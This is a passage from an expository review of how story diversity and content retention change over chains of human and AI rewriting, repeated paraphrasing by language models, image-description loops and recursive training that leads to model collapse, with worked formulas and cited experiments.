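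The plan was to run six chains per condition for each of four writing prompts. A story's diversity score was one minus its average embedding similarity to the stories that other chains wrote from the same prompt, in the same condition and at the same stage. The human stories scored 0.53 and the AI stories 0.19. As in the lost-key experiment, raters found the AI stories more creative, giving them 5.10 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.35 for the human stories.

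Li and colleagues describe their findings as consistent with those of Shiiku and colleagues. This is true of creativity, but the two experiments differ on which group is more diverse. The instructions can't easily explain the difference, since both called for creativity. A better explanation is that a shared story kept the human versions similar in the lost-key experiment, while the stories here had only a prompt in common. The switch from comparing words to comparing embeddings may also have contributed, and rescoring each set of stories with the other measure would show how much.

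To see what the contributors actually did, the researchers had another language model, Grok 4.6, label each change to a story element such as a character or a causal link. Here are the average shares of five kinds of change:

| Change | Human chains | AI chains |
|---|---|---|
| Originate a new element | 51% | 37% |
| Drop an element | 14% | Not given |
| Transform an element | 8% | Not given |
| Paraphrase an element | Not given | 44% |
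| Elaborate on an element | Not given | 10% |

People were more likely to remove or transform the text they received, while the AI agents mostly kept it and reworded it. So the AI stories in this experiment retained much of their original content but differed little from one another. For example, two AI chains that started from the same prompt both produced a story about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter. The two stories stayed similar because the agents made few changes to the content as they revised.

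The gap in diversity between human and AI stories was widest in the first drafts. From the first draft to the second revision, the diversity of the human stories fell by 0.11, while that of the AI stories rose by 0.024. People also changed their stories more than the AI did, so these results do not show that dropping material makes stories diverse.

In one human chain, for example, the draft had strayed from the prompt and told of a young man sleeping on a bench. The next person to revise it returned to the prompt by turning the scene into the first conscious experience of an AI. The story's creativity rating rose from 3.75 to 5.75, but the story also became more like what other people were writing. Li and colleagues attribute the small rise in the AI chains largely to paraphrase, which can change a story's embedding without changing its plot.

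The figure of 0.19 partly reflects the settings, since all the AI agents ran at a temperature of 0.5 with the same random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). When the researchers raised the temperature to 1 and used a new seed for every call, diversity rose but stayed below the human level at every stage. Giving each agent a different persona had a similar effect. Both results come from a single model, which was already old by the time of the study.

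### Mixing people and AI agents

In the lost-key experiment, the mixed network started about as diverse as the human-only one and ended as the most diverse of the three. Shiiku and colleagues attribute this to a balance between continuity from people and novelty from AI agents. Part of the gain arose because the mixed network took longer to move away from John and his key than the AI-only network, which did so within the first few iterations. More of the mixed network's initial rise in diversity therefore fell within the measured period. But this difference in timing can't explain why the mixed network finished above the AI-only one.

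Mixed sets also tend to be diverse for a purely arithmetical reason. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) explain it in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, using a model of what happens as more people write with the same AI agent. They define diversity as the average dissimilarity of two randomly drawn works. If similarity can only be 0 or 1, this equals the index $H$.

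The model has three ingredients besides the share of people who use the agent, $x$. One is the agent's own diversity, $D_{\text{AI}}$, and another is the dissimilarity between human and AI works, $D_{\text{between}}$. The last is the agent's influence, $\lambda$, which says how far works that people produce with the agent resemble the agent's own. At $\lambda=0$ they are like purely human works, and at $\lambda=1$ they are like purely AI ones. The effective share of AI-like works is then $y=\lambda x$, and

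$$D=(1-y)^2D_{\text{people}}+y^2D_{\text{AI}}+2y(1-y)D_{\text{between}}.$$

The terms cover drawing two human-like stories, two AI-like stories, or one of each. Suppose $D_{\text{people}}=0.6$, $D_{\text{AI}}=0.2$ and $D_{\text{between}}=0.7$. With no AI-like stories, diversity is 0.60. It peaks at about 0.62 when a sixth of the stories are AI-like, drops to 0.55 at one half, and ends at 0.20 when all of them are. A few AI-like stories raise diversity because they differ from the human-like ones, but as their share grows, their similarity to one another lowers it.

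Nguyen and colleagues tested the model on two tasks. One was to write a story of three to five sentences around three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". They collected 50 stories for each of four word sets in each of 11 settings. In one setting, people worked alone. The other ten used five divisions of labour with each of two kinds of agent. The divisions ranged from copying the agent's story to writing one's own from its ideas. One agent was a single model, Qwen3-235B, and the other drew on five models and many personas.

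With the single model, diversity fell most steeply when people copied its stories. When it supplied ideas and people wrote the stories, diversity was only slightly below the human-only level, even if everyone used it. The agent with several models and personas gave higher diversity in most settings, and some curves peaked at partial adoption, as the formula allows. *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect* reports a similar result. Writers in that experiment had access to story plots from ten AI personas, and their stories could remain as diverse as those of people who wrote without AI.

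To check the predictions, the researchers left out one of the ten AI settings at a time, fitted the model's coefficients to the others and predicted the one left out. For stories, the average error was 0.034 when the prediction used only the share of users and the diversity of human stories. Adding the agent's diversity and its dissimilarity from people reduced the error to 0.020, and adding its influence reduced it to 0.016. The predictions are good but apply to a narrow situation. The researchers simulated different levels of adoption by mixing stories from separate settings, and no participant built on another's story. The model describes one round of writing and has no term for what happens when the output of one round becomes the input to the next.

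The formula gives a baseline for the lost-key experiment that the original comparison lacks. The human-only and AI-only networks had average diversity scores of 0.823 and 0.880. If we assume that a human story and an AI story have an average dissimilarity of 0.95, pooling equal numbers of stories from the two networks would give a diversity of 0.90, higher than either network alone, even though the people and the agents never interacted. The mixed network's estimated final score of 0.91 is close to this. High diversity in a mixed network therefore doesn't by itself show that people and agents changed each other's stories.

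*Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a follow-up by Shiiku and colleagues, provides better evidence of that. It involved 1,363 people and 7,865 AI agents. The AI-only networks again began with high diversity, but this time it declined markedly. Mixed networks had the highest diversity across iterations and also high creativity, whereas their creativity ratings were the lowest in the first experiment. People in mixed networks also wrote more diverse stories than people in human-only ones. Pooling human and AI stories can't explain this difference, because the comparison includes only stories written by people. But contact with AI versions might have increased diversity just by drawing people away from a shared starting story.

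That alternative explains the agents' results less well. In a conference abstract, *Collective Creativity in Human–AI Hybrid Societies*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues report that AI agents also maintained higher diversity when they interacted with people. If people pass on more of the original, agents in a mixed network should have more of it in common, making their stories more alike. Their higher diversity instead suggests that human contributions slow the agents' convergence on shared themes.

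Mixed groups of people and AI had a similar advantage outside storytelling. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) had participants guess a hidden word and scored each guess by how close it was in meaning. Youngblood and colleagues report that the AI-only groups settled on a single strategy in 99 percent of rounds, and that mixed groups kept more variation than AI-only groups and scored better than either human-only or AI-only groups.

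How long a human contribution lasts depends on the stage at which it is made. In a second experiment with the six-stage writing chains, Li, Hu and their co-workers gave people one role and left the rest to GPT-4 Turbo. The final diversity was 0.40 when people revised, 0.36 when they wrote the plan, 0.28 when they wrote the draft and 0.21 when they only reviewed. The last figure was indistinguishable from that of a fully automated chain. All four arrangements produced far less diverse stories than the all-human chains.

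Human revisions had the advantage that no AI agent rewrote the text after the last one. The two later AI revisions reduced diversity by 0.04 when people had written the plan and by 0.08 when they had written the draft. Most elements of the human plans nevertheless survived. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents kept the ideas but made the wording more alike, which would lower diversity as measured by embeddings. A chain can therefore retain most plot elements while its stories become more similar in wording.

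## Repeated rewriting by a model that does not change

The effect of rewriting is easiest to isolate in a retelling chain where one model rewrites a text repeatedly. Each time, the model receives the same instruction and only the latest version of the text.

Each text then depends only on the one before it, so the sequence is a Markov chain whose states are whole texts, like the chain of hypotheses in iterated learning. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* writes $P(s'\mid s)$ for the probability that the model turns text $s$ into text $s'$, given a particular prompt and sampling settings. A chain may enter a recurrent class, which is a set of texts that it keeps revisiting and can't leave. If there is only one such class, every chain ends up in it, wherever it started. If there are several, the original text can affect which one the chain enters, in which case some information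 about the original is never lost.

### Short cycles and long runs of new sentences

Under greedy decoding, a model always takes the most probable next token, so each text has essentially one successor. Once a text recurs, the chain repeats the same cycle forever. In the experiments, the chains began to cycle after only a few steps. When Qwen2.5-7B repeatedly rephrased "We begin with a prologue", it alternated between "begin" and "start". Llama-3.1-8B alternated between a story that "commences" with a prologue and a narrative that "begins" with one. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar short cycles over 15 rounds of paraphrasing, across several models, text lengths and prompts.

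Sampling usually delays the repetition. At a temperature of 0.7, Llama's sentence grew from five words to 36 in 50 steps. By then it described the prologue as offering background information, establishing the setting and laying a solid foundation for later events. At the same temperature, Qwen was still switching between "begin" and "start".

To see how common each pattern is, the researchers took 150 opening sentences from each of three collections: book summaries, film scripts and BBC news. With sampling, GPT-4o-mini produced an average of 24 to 31 distinct sentences per chain in 50 steps, depending on the collection, and 104 to 163 in 500. Between two thirds and three quarters of the chains still produced sentences new to the chain in the last 50 steps. In most chains, however, about ten recurring sentences made up the majority of the steps. Between 5 and 11 percent of the chains had almost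 stopped changing, with at most three distinct sentences in the last 50 steps.

When the model rephrased whole paragraphs 50 times, it rarely repeated a paragraph exactly, but some short sentences never changed. For example, "Hooray for best friends!" appeared in all 50 versions. Alternating between two prompts or two models increased the number of distinct sentences but did not eliminate repeats.

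These counts measure diversity within a single chain, and only diversity of wording, since a sentence with one word changed counts as new. They don't show whether different chains become alike. The researchers also measured how similar each sentence was to the one before it, which shows how fast a chain is changing but not how much of the original remains.

### The start can only fade, but diversity can go either way

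Two mathematical results in the same paper separate the influence of the original from the variety of the output. Suppose many chains start from one text and many others from a different text. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the distributions of texts in the two groups at a given step. The Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(X\,\|\,Y)=\sum_s X(s)\log\frac{X(s)}{Y(s)},$$

is zero if the distributions are identical, and the larger it is, the easier it is to tell the groups apart. After one more rewriting step,

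$$D(XP\,\|\,YP)\le D(X\,\|\,Y).$$

The model sees only the current text, so rewriting can preserve or lose information about where the chain began, but can't add any. Unlike the theorem about convergence to the prior, this result doesn't assume that the model reasons like a Bayesian learner. It is also weaker, because it shows only that the divergence can't increase, not that it must decrease. The divergence stays the same under perfect copying, for example, or when the chains follow two separate cycles.

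Entropy, a measure of diversity, follows no such rule. It is

$$S(X)=-\sum_s X(s)\log_2 X(s),$$

which is 0 if all the texts are the same and grows as they spread over more possibilities. Entropy could never fall if the probabilities of arriving at each text, summed over all the texts that might precede it, came to exactly 1. Language models don't satisfy this condition. When many different texts lead to the same few rewrites, entropy can fall, and when one text leads to many different rewrites, it can rise.

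Suppose half of the stories begin with a happy ending and half with a sad one, and each rewriting step turns a happy ending into a sad one 10 percent of the time and a sad ending into a happy one 30 percent of the time. In the long run, 75 percent of endings are happy. At any step, the total entropy of the endings is the average entropy among chains that share an original ending, plus the information that the current ending gives about the original one.

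| Step | Entropy among chains with the same start | Information about the start | Total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.92 |
| Long run | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |

Rewriting can never increase the information about the start, but total entropy can rise or fall, as $H$ could in the earlier example with two endings. Here, the random variation introduced by rewriting makes up for most of the lost information, so total entropy falls by only 19 percent even though no information about the original ending remains. If all the stories start with happy endings instead, total entropy rises from 0 to 0.81.

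### Measuring the pull of an attractor

An attractor is a kind of text, or a value of a text property, that chains move toward from different starting points. A cycle reached from only one starting sentence isn't an attractor in this sense. Perez and colleagues developed a way to estimate where an attractor lies and how strongly it pulls, and applied it to six models in their telephone-game experiment.

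They scored each text for toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. For each property, they fitted a straight line that predicts the value after 50 steps from the value in the original text:

$$x_{50}=a+b\,x_0.$$

If the same line also describes the next 50 steps, then $x_{100}=a+b\,x_{50}$, and so on. The value that stays the same is $x^*=a/(1-b)$, and after $k$ blocks of 50 steps

$$x_{50k}-x^*=b^k\,(x_0-x^*).$$

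As long as $b$ is between −1 and 1, the distance to $x^*$ shrinks with each block. The attractor's position is $x^*$ and its strength is $1-b$. For example, if $a=0.36$ and $b=0.1$, the position is 0.4 and the strength is 0.9. A text that starts at −0.6, one unit from the attractor, is at 0.3 after the first 50 steps, a tenth of a unit away.

Every combination of model, task and property had a theoretical attractor of this kind. Attraction was strongest when the models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it and weakest when they rephrased it. In a further experiment that changed only how much freedom the instruction allowed, more open instructions also produced stronger attraction. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other three properties.

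Strength measures how little the starting value still matters, so it is closer to a measure of retention than of diversity. With two Llama 3 models, for instance, the positivity scores split into two separate peaks. If half of the final texts scored 0.9 and half scored −0.9, whatever their original scores were, the fitted line would be flat. This would give an attractor of maximum strength at 0, even though no texts scored 0 and the scores were still sharply divided.

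Diversity depends on how the 100 texts at each step are distributed. Toxicity scores quickly gathered in a narrow peak near zero, which is a clear loss of diversity. Positivity scores kept much of their original spread when the models rephrased the texts and changed more when the instructions were open. Average length fell with GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B and rose with GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral-8x7B, so a story's length after many steps would depend on which model rewrote it.

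Raising the temperature of Llama3-8B strengthened attraction when the model rephrased a text or took inspiration from it, but not when it continued the text. Perez and colleagues suggest that a higher temperature loosens the constraints of a narrow task, whereas an open task has few constraints to begin with. A higher temperature makes output more varied, but more random rewriting can also remove the original content faster, which may explain the stronger attraction.

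The instruction-tuned versions of Mixtral-8x7B and Llama3-70B had stronger attractors for toxicity than their base versions, but weaker ones for difficulty. They also moved toward shorter and more difficult texts. The researchers suggest that tuning strengthens an attractor where people's preferences are strong and uniform, as they are about toxicity, and weakens it where preferences vary. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on two models and four text properties, none of which describes plot.

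### Which details survive

Perez and colleagues tracked properties that any text has. *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) tracked particular details instead. The researchers wrote a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries and marked 26 elements in it, such as names, sums of money, quotations and expressions of doubt. They gave Gemini 3.0 Flash the article with the instruction to "share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent", and ran 100 chains of 100 steps each.

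On average, 8.8 of the 26 elements survived, and most of the loss occurred in the first 20 steps. The text shrank to about 50 words. The city's name survived in every chain and the City Council in half of them. Sums of money also lasted well. The result of the council vote survived in 30 percent of chains. Most quotations, percentages and expressions of doubt disappeared, typically within one to three steps. When the researchers asked the model at the end to write for a human reader, the missing details did not come back.

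This measures retention, and much of the loss comes from the instruction. An agent that passes on only the important parts has to leave something out, and the next agent selects again from what is left. The text stabilises once the model treats everything remaining as important. The figure of nine elements therefore applies to this article and this instruction, and shouldn't be taken as a general limit on what AI agents retain.

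Selection also favours some kinds of story content over others. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, asked an early version of ChatGPT to shorten texts from five earlier experiments with people. Over three steps, negative, social, threatening and stereotype-consistent content survived better than other content, as it had with people. In a story about a flight to Australia, ambiguous details, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, mostly became negative. Most of the change happened in the first step. These results, too, concern retention. Different stories might become more alike if they lost the same kinds of detail, but the researchers didn't compare the stories with one another.

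Summaries of the same length can preserve more when each writer sees more than the previous summary. In Liu (2026), *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, agents played small text-based games with hidden rules and left notes of up to 300 characters for their successors. In a chain of eight agents, each of whom saw only the previous note and its own game, much of what the agents could have learned was lost. Letting the writers read the full record of earlier games recovered 70 to 82 percent of this loss without lengthening the notes, at least for the stronger models on the games where the loss was largest. Liu measured how much knowledge was retained, not how much of a story, but the result shows that summarising summaries loses more than summarising once.

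Details can also disappear when the model is told to preserve everything. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. They measured retention by splitting each result into small claims, which another model checked against the original. One text, translated through Thai, began as a story about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off the vehicle and wrote off a passing car. By the tenth round, the story had changed so that a bus was fined. By the hundredth, it was about a small car being compensated for a collision with a rock.

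Losses were smallest with French, German and Dutch, and largest with Thai. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on less Thai. More restrictive prompts and lower temperatures preserved more of the facts. Near a temperature of zero, Llama-3.1-8B lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and then stabilised, but at a temperature of 1 it kept losing accuracy. In the rephrasing chains, sampling gave more distinct sentences per chain than greedy decoding. So randomness can reduce retention while increasing diversity within a chain.

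### Certainty and emotion

Ghafouri and Ferrara's other experiments come closer to measuring diversity across chains, because they started from texts that differed in a controlled way. Ten texts made the same claims about artificial sweeteners and weight, in language ranging from very hesitant to absolutely certain. Their average certainty scores ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. After 100 steps, all ten averages were close to 4.4, though their order still slightly reflected the original one.

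The researchers report a 98.5 percent reduction in variance between the average scores of the ten groups of chains. This reflects how far the influence of the starting text had faded, but leaves out differences between chains that began with the same text. Based on the reported effect sizes, scores within a group appear to have had a standard deviation of a little over half a point. Including this variation, total variance still fell by roughly 90 percent. In this case, the original level of certainty disappeared and levels of certainty also became less diverse.

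The results for emotion are less uniform. Five posts about a career change expressed different emotions, and the researchers ran 100 chains from each. A language model then judged which of the five emotions best described each final text. The final shares in this table follow from the rates at which posts changed from one emotion to another:

| Emotion | Share of texts at the start | Posts that kept this emotion | Share of texts after 100 steps |
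|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 20% | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 20% | 94% | 19% |
| Joy | 20% | 89% | 32% |
| Hope | 20% | 32% | 21% |
| Disgust | 20% | 4% | 1% |

Only a third of the hopeful posts stayed hopeful, but hope was as common at the end as at the start because most posts about disgust had become hopeful. Disgust had even lower retention and nearly vanished, because almost no posts about other emotions turned into posts about disgust. Low retention alone therefore didn't make an emotion rare. The index $H$ fell only from 0.80 to about 0.75, although one of the five emotions was almost gone.

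In another set of posts, which varied in emotional intensity, every post became calmer, and the most intense ones changed the most. The posts still differed at the end. On a seven-point scale, their average intensity ranged from 2.3 to 6.8 at the start and from 1.1 to 3.7 at the end. The post that began as the second most intense ended up calmer than one that began with only mild feeling.

The last instruction had more effect on anxiety in the posts than the 100 steps before it. When the researchers asked the model to prepare the final texts for a human reader, the share of anxious posts that remained anxious dropped from 96 to 27 percent, and most of the others became hopeful. A new instruction amounts to a different Markov chain, so a chain's apparent stability can depend on repeating the same instruction.

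Ghafouri and Ferrara then asked about 200 people per experiment to read either an original or its final rewrite. Readers of the original library article answered 81 percent of factual questions correctly, while readers of the final rewrite answered 42 percent correctly. People found the rewritten texts about sweeteners more credible than the originals, whether those were hesitant or certain, but they found the rewritten emotional posts less genuine. Readers may trust a text more after it has lost detail, so their approval is a poor test of how much content survives.

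### Pictures that turn into lighthouses

Loops that alternate between words and images show the most dramatic convergence. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) had one model draw a picture from a description and another describe the picture in at most 50 words. That description became the prompt for the next picture. They started from 100 prompts, chosen to be as different as possible, and ran each at seven temperatures, for a total of 700 runs of 100 rounds.

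One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents for a peace deal. Its pictures then showed people reading in a library, a grander library, and finally a luxurious red room. Many other runs ended with stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, cities at night or palatial interiors. Hintze and colleagues sorted the final descriptions into 12 groups by meaning and found the same groups across temperatures. They attribute the shared motifs to the pictures in the models' training data. Similarly, a chain of Bayesian learners drifts toward what the learners already expected.

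The study measured both retention and diversity. The final descriptions had a cosine distance of about 0.85 to 0.87 from the early ones, where 0 means that two embeddings point the same way and 1 means that they are unrelated. Higher temperatures produced larger changes between rounds but didn't prevent convergence. The pattern also appeared in 16 pairings of four image models with four describing models, though the exact motifs varied.

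The pictures visibly converge, but the number 12 is less informative than it seems. The researchers found roughly 15 to 20 groups at each temperature separately, but only 12 when they combined all the temperatures. A larger collection can't contain fewer distinct motifs than one of its parts, so their method must have sorted the combined collection more coarsely. Some of the groups are also broad, such as "natural landscapes and animals". If all 12 were equally common, $H$ would be 0.92, only slightly below the 0.99 for 100 equally common themes.

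The 50-word limit may have strengthened the effect, because each description had to leave out most of the picture. A story chain without one could retain more. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) found that consecutive pictures in a similar loop were generally alike from the second round onward. This shows that each chain settled quickly, but different chains could have settled on different pictures.

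Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them* reports that in runs of up to 1,000 rounds, chains that had settled on one generic motif sometimes switched suddenly to another after several hundred rounds. Because a chain can leave these motifs, they are not recurrent classes in the strict sense. After 100 rounds, the original prompt may still influence which motif a chain is in, even if nothing in the picture resembles the prompt. Over a much longer run, the share of each motif would depend increasingly on how easily chains enter and leave it.

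## How recursive training removes rare material

When an unchanging model repeatedly rewrites a story, a theme that drops out can return in a later version. Recursive training also changes the model, and themes can disappear even if every model copies its training stories perfectly.

### Sample, fit, sample again

In the simplest version of recursive training, each model learns only from the $n$ stories its predecessor wrote. Shumailov and colleagues name three sources of error in this process.

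Statistical approximation error arises because the corpus is finite. If a theme makes up a share $p$ of what the model writes, the probability that it is missing from $n$ stories is $(1-p)^n$. This probability is about 37 percent for a theme expected to appear once and less than 1 percent for one expected to appear five times. The error mostly affects rare themes, and it disappears as the sample grows.

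Functional expressivity error arises when the model can't represent the data. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data with two separate peaks puts a lot of probability in the gap between them. On its own, this error causes damage only in the first generation, because the next model trains on data with one peak, which a bell curve can fit.

Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure, such as the way gradient descent searches for a solution. It would remain even with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent anything.

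Low-temperature sampling can also remove rare material, even when a model has learned its training data perfectly. Suppose 60 percent of stories end happily, every model samples endings at a temperature of 0.5, and the next model learns the resulting proportions exactly. The share of happy endings rises to 69 percent after one generation, then to 84, 96 and 99.8 percent over the next three. More data wouldn't prevent this, because each model already learns the proportions exactly. The effect compounds because each model starts from its predecessor's outputs. In the earlier example with two endings, every learner started from the same prior, so samplers at the same temperature settled at 83 percent. Real models apply temperature to words rather than endings, which makes the effect on plots harder to calculate.

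Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare material early model collapse. In late model collapse, the outputs barely resemble the original data and often vary much less.

### The first well-known experiment

In their language-model experiment, the researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then gave it each 64-token block of the articles and had it predict the next 64 tokens. These predictions became the training data for the next model.

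The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between. Higher perplexity on human-written test articles means the model predicts them less well. Perplexity rose from about 20 to 28 over the generations when the researchers kept none of the original data, and only slightly when they kept a tenth of it.

Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled architectural history, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. To check whether such repetition was causing the collapse, the researchers penalised repeated phrases during generation. This made the models worse, with perplexity about double the original.

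The later models mostly wrote text to which the original model gave a high probability, but they also wrote some that it would never have produced. So they lost rare human material and added their own errors. A test that only counted unusual passages could score those errors as diversity.

The experiment can't show how much each source of error contributed. The researchers generated text with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable continuations at each step and outputs the best one. Standard beam search involves no random draws, so it is closer to sampling at a very low temperature than to sampling from the model's full distribution. But every generation continued the same human-written passages, which probably helped keep the topics varied.

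### Drift with perfect copying

Finite sampling is easier to study on its own. Suppose that a new model writes each story by exactly copying one chosen at random from its training corpus, so that the probability of each theme equals its share of the corpus. We can then ask how finite sampling changes the index $H$, the probability that two randomly drawn stories have different themes.

Draw two stories from the new corpus, with replacement. With probability $1/n$, both draws pick the same story, so the themes are the same. Otherwise they pick two stories that the model wrote independently, and these have different themes with probability $H_t$. Therefore

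$$E[H_{t+1}\mid H_t]=\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)H_t,$$

and after $t$ generations

$$E[H_t]=H_0\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^t.$$

Suppose the original corpus has 100 equally common themes and each generation contains 100 stories. A given theme has a $0.99^{100}$, or 37 percent, chance of being missing from the first new corpus, so about 63 themes survive. The index $H$ falls only from 0.99 to 0.98, because it loses an average of 1 percent per generation. After 100 generations, however, its expected value is 0.36, and only two or three themes remain on average.

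Eventually only one theme remains. Shumailov and his co-workers show that the probability that a given theme is the one that remains equals its original share. Drift therefore does not systematically favor happy endings, space travel or any other theme. Separate lineages would mostly end up with different themes, so their pooled stories could still have an $H$ close to 0.99 after $H$ had fallen to 0 within each lineage.

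The stories that remain are exact copies of the originals, but diversity falls because the model copies some stories several times and others not at all. In a simple retelling chain, each story has exactly one successor, so no story is lost this way. How faithfully agents retell a story therefore doesn't predict the speed of drift, which depends on the size of the corpus. The lost-key experiment was a partial exception to the one-successor rule, because participants chose which neighbouring story to rewrite and could leave others without successors.

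A large corpus protects common themes much better than one-off stories. Drift is very slow in a large corpus, taking about $0.69n$ generations to halve $H$, or roughly 690,000 generations with a million stories. But a theme expected to appear only once per generation still has a 37 percent chance of disappearing at the next step.

A similar result holds for quantities that vary continuously, such as story length. If each generation fits a bell curve to a fixed number of samples from the previous generation, the curve's spread eventually shrinks to zero. Its mean also drifts, and the expected squared distance from the original distribution grows without limit.

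The idea of drift in chains of learners predates large language models. *Structural Drift* (Crutchfield and Whalen, 2012) used the game of Telephone to introduce a theory of how random variation in small samples changes what successive learners infer.

### The prior as mutation

Biologists call the process above the Wright–Fisher model, in which each generation consists of $n$ copies drawn at random from the one before. Reali and Griffiths (2010) proved in *Words as alleles* that the Bayesian learners described earlier, who adopt the posterior mean, follow this model with mutation added.

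Suppose there are $k$ possible themes, and $c_i$ of the $n$ training stories are about theme $i$. With the prior parameter $\gamma$, the learner's share for that theme becomes

$$\frac{c_i+\gamma}{n+k\gamma}=(1-u)\frac{c_i}{n}+u\,\frac{1}{k},\qquad u=\frac{k\gamma}{n+k\gamma}.$$

The right-hand side describes someone who usually copies the theme of a random training story but, with probability $u$, picks a theme at random from the full list. This random pick is a mutation, and $u$ is the mutation rate. The prior can bring back a theme that the training corpus has lost.

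Even a little mutation makes a large difference to the long-run outcome. With 100 possible themes and 100 stories per generation, the average $H$ settles at these values:

| Chance of picking a theme from the full list | Long-run average $H$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.17 |
| 1% | 0.66 |
| 5% | 0.91 |

When developers fine-tune the same base model in every round, its earlier training can play a similar role. But a real model is unlikely to produce all possible themes equally often. If its earlier training makes a few themes much more likely than the rest, the model will keep reintroducing those few, which adds much less diversity.

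Blythe also warns that the match with genetics is exact only under certain assumptions. The prior must have a particular form, and the learner must adopt the posterior mean, learn from one predecessor in a single batch, and not change afterwards. Neural networks may not meet these conditions, so whether they drift at the predicted rate has to be tested.

### Networks that smooth and networks that sharpen

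*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, September 2026) compared several trained networks with exact drift. The networks departed from it in opposite directions.

Two networks that generated sequences smoothed the distribution, giving some probability to items they had never seen in training. They collapsed more slowly than drift predicts but kept producing spurious items. An image autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs pictures, sharpened the distribution instead, favouring the most common kinds of picture. It collapsed faster than drift predicts.

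The autoencoder drew thirty varieties of handwritten digits (ten digits in three stroke thicknesses). In each generation, Gilestro trained a fresh copy only on the digits the previous one had drawn. After fifteen generations, a separate classifier detected only one variety, and the pictures had become a single blurred shape.

Adding mutation toward a prior to the drift model was enough to reproduce the smoothing, and adding temperature was enough to reproduce the sharpening. The same two ideas therefore describe both simple learners and these trained networks. However, the sequence generators were small and learned from artificial data, so their slower collapse doesn't show that large language models also smooth.

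Smoothing also makes collapse harder to measure. A network can still produce every variety but in the wrong proportions, so counting the surviving varieties understates the collapse. For smoothing networks, Gilestro instead used the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the model's, which also reflects the proportions.

Diffusion models generate pictures by removing noise step by step, and developers stop this sampling procedure slightly early for numerical reasons. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) proved in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* that stopping early can make the models lose detail over repeated training, even if every model learns perfectly. Each generation learns from slightly blurred data and adds more blur. Fine structure fades fastest, and separate peaks in the data can merge.

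*Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (Yoon, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that repeatedly fine-tuned an image model on its own pictures and varied a dozen factors. The guidance scale had the largest effect on the speed of degradation. A higher guidance scale makes pictures match their prompts more closely but reduces variety, much as a lower temperature does for text. Pokémon pictures degraded most slowly at an intermediate setting. High guidance led to saturated colours and repetitive patterns, while low guidance led to blur. So sampling more broadly doesn't always slow the decline, because it may also pass on more errors.

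### Six generations of story-writing models

Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) ran the most relevant early test with stories in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a slightly larger relative of the model in Shumailov and colleagues' experiment, on 272,600 human stories, each written in response to a prompt on Reddit. The fine-tuned model then wrote a new story for every training prompt. They trained a fresh copy of OPT-350M on only those stories, had it write the next set, and continued this way for six generations.

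The models sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and considered only the most likely words that together made up 90 percent of the probability. The researchers compared the results on separate test prompts. To measure variety of syntax, they represented the grammatical structure of each sentence as a tree and calculated the average distance between trees. For variety of meaning, they compared sentence embeddings. Higher scores mean more diversity:

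| Measure | Human stories | First model | Sixth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct words as a share of all words | 2.23% | 0.84% | 0.61% |
| Distinct three-word sequences as a share of all such sequences | 70.6% | 44.2% | 38.6% |
| Variety of syntax | 4.84 | 4.23 | 1.96 |
| Variety of meaning | 43.7 | 41.4 | 42.5 |

The first model learned from human stories, so the gap between its stories and the human ones arose before any training on synthetic text. That gap accounts for more than four fifths of the total fall in distinct three-word sequences. But most of the decline in the syntax score came later, when it more than halved between the first model and the sixth.

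Drift can't explain the decline in syntactic diversity. The formula for $H$ also applies to the average distance between pairs of stories, because two draws of the same story have a distance of zero. With 272,600 stories per generation, drift would lower this average by about 0.002 percent over five rounds. Narrow sampling and the models' learning biases are more plausible causes, although the experiment didn't separate them.

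Guo and his co-workers also tested news summaries and scientific abstracts, and concluded that diversity falls fastest for stories because they give the model the most freedom. The results support this for syntax, but not for words once recursive training has begun. Between the first and sixth models, the share of distinct three-word sequences fell by 19 percentage points for summaries and for abstracts, but by 6 points for stories. The summaries and abstracts were generated with lower temperatures and a narrower choice of words, which may have sped up the loss, but the tasks also differ in other ways, so this comparison alone can't show that these settings were responsible.

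Meaning remained about as varied as before, but the stories became less coherent from one sentence to the next. The models may still have told fewer kinds of story, because the measure of variety compares sentences and could miss plots that many stories shared. Every generation also responded to the same human-written prompts, which kept bringing varied subjects back into the training data. A loop in which models invented their own prompts might lose more variety.

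### When every text uses the same random numbers

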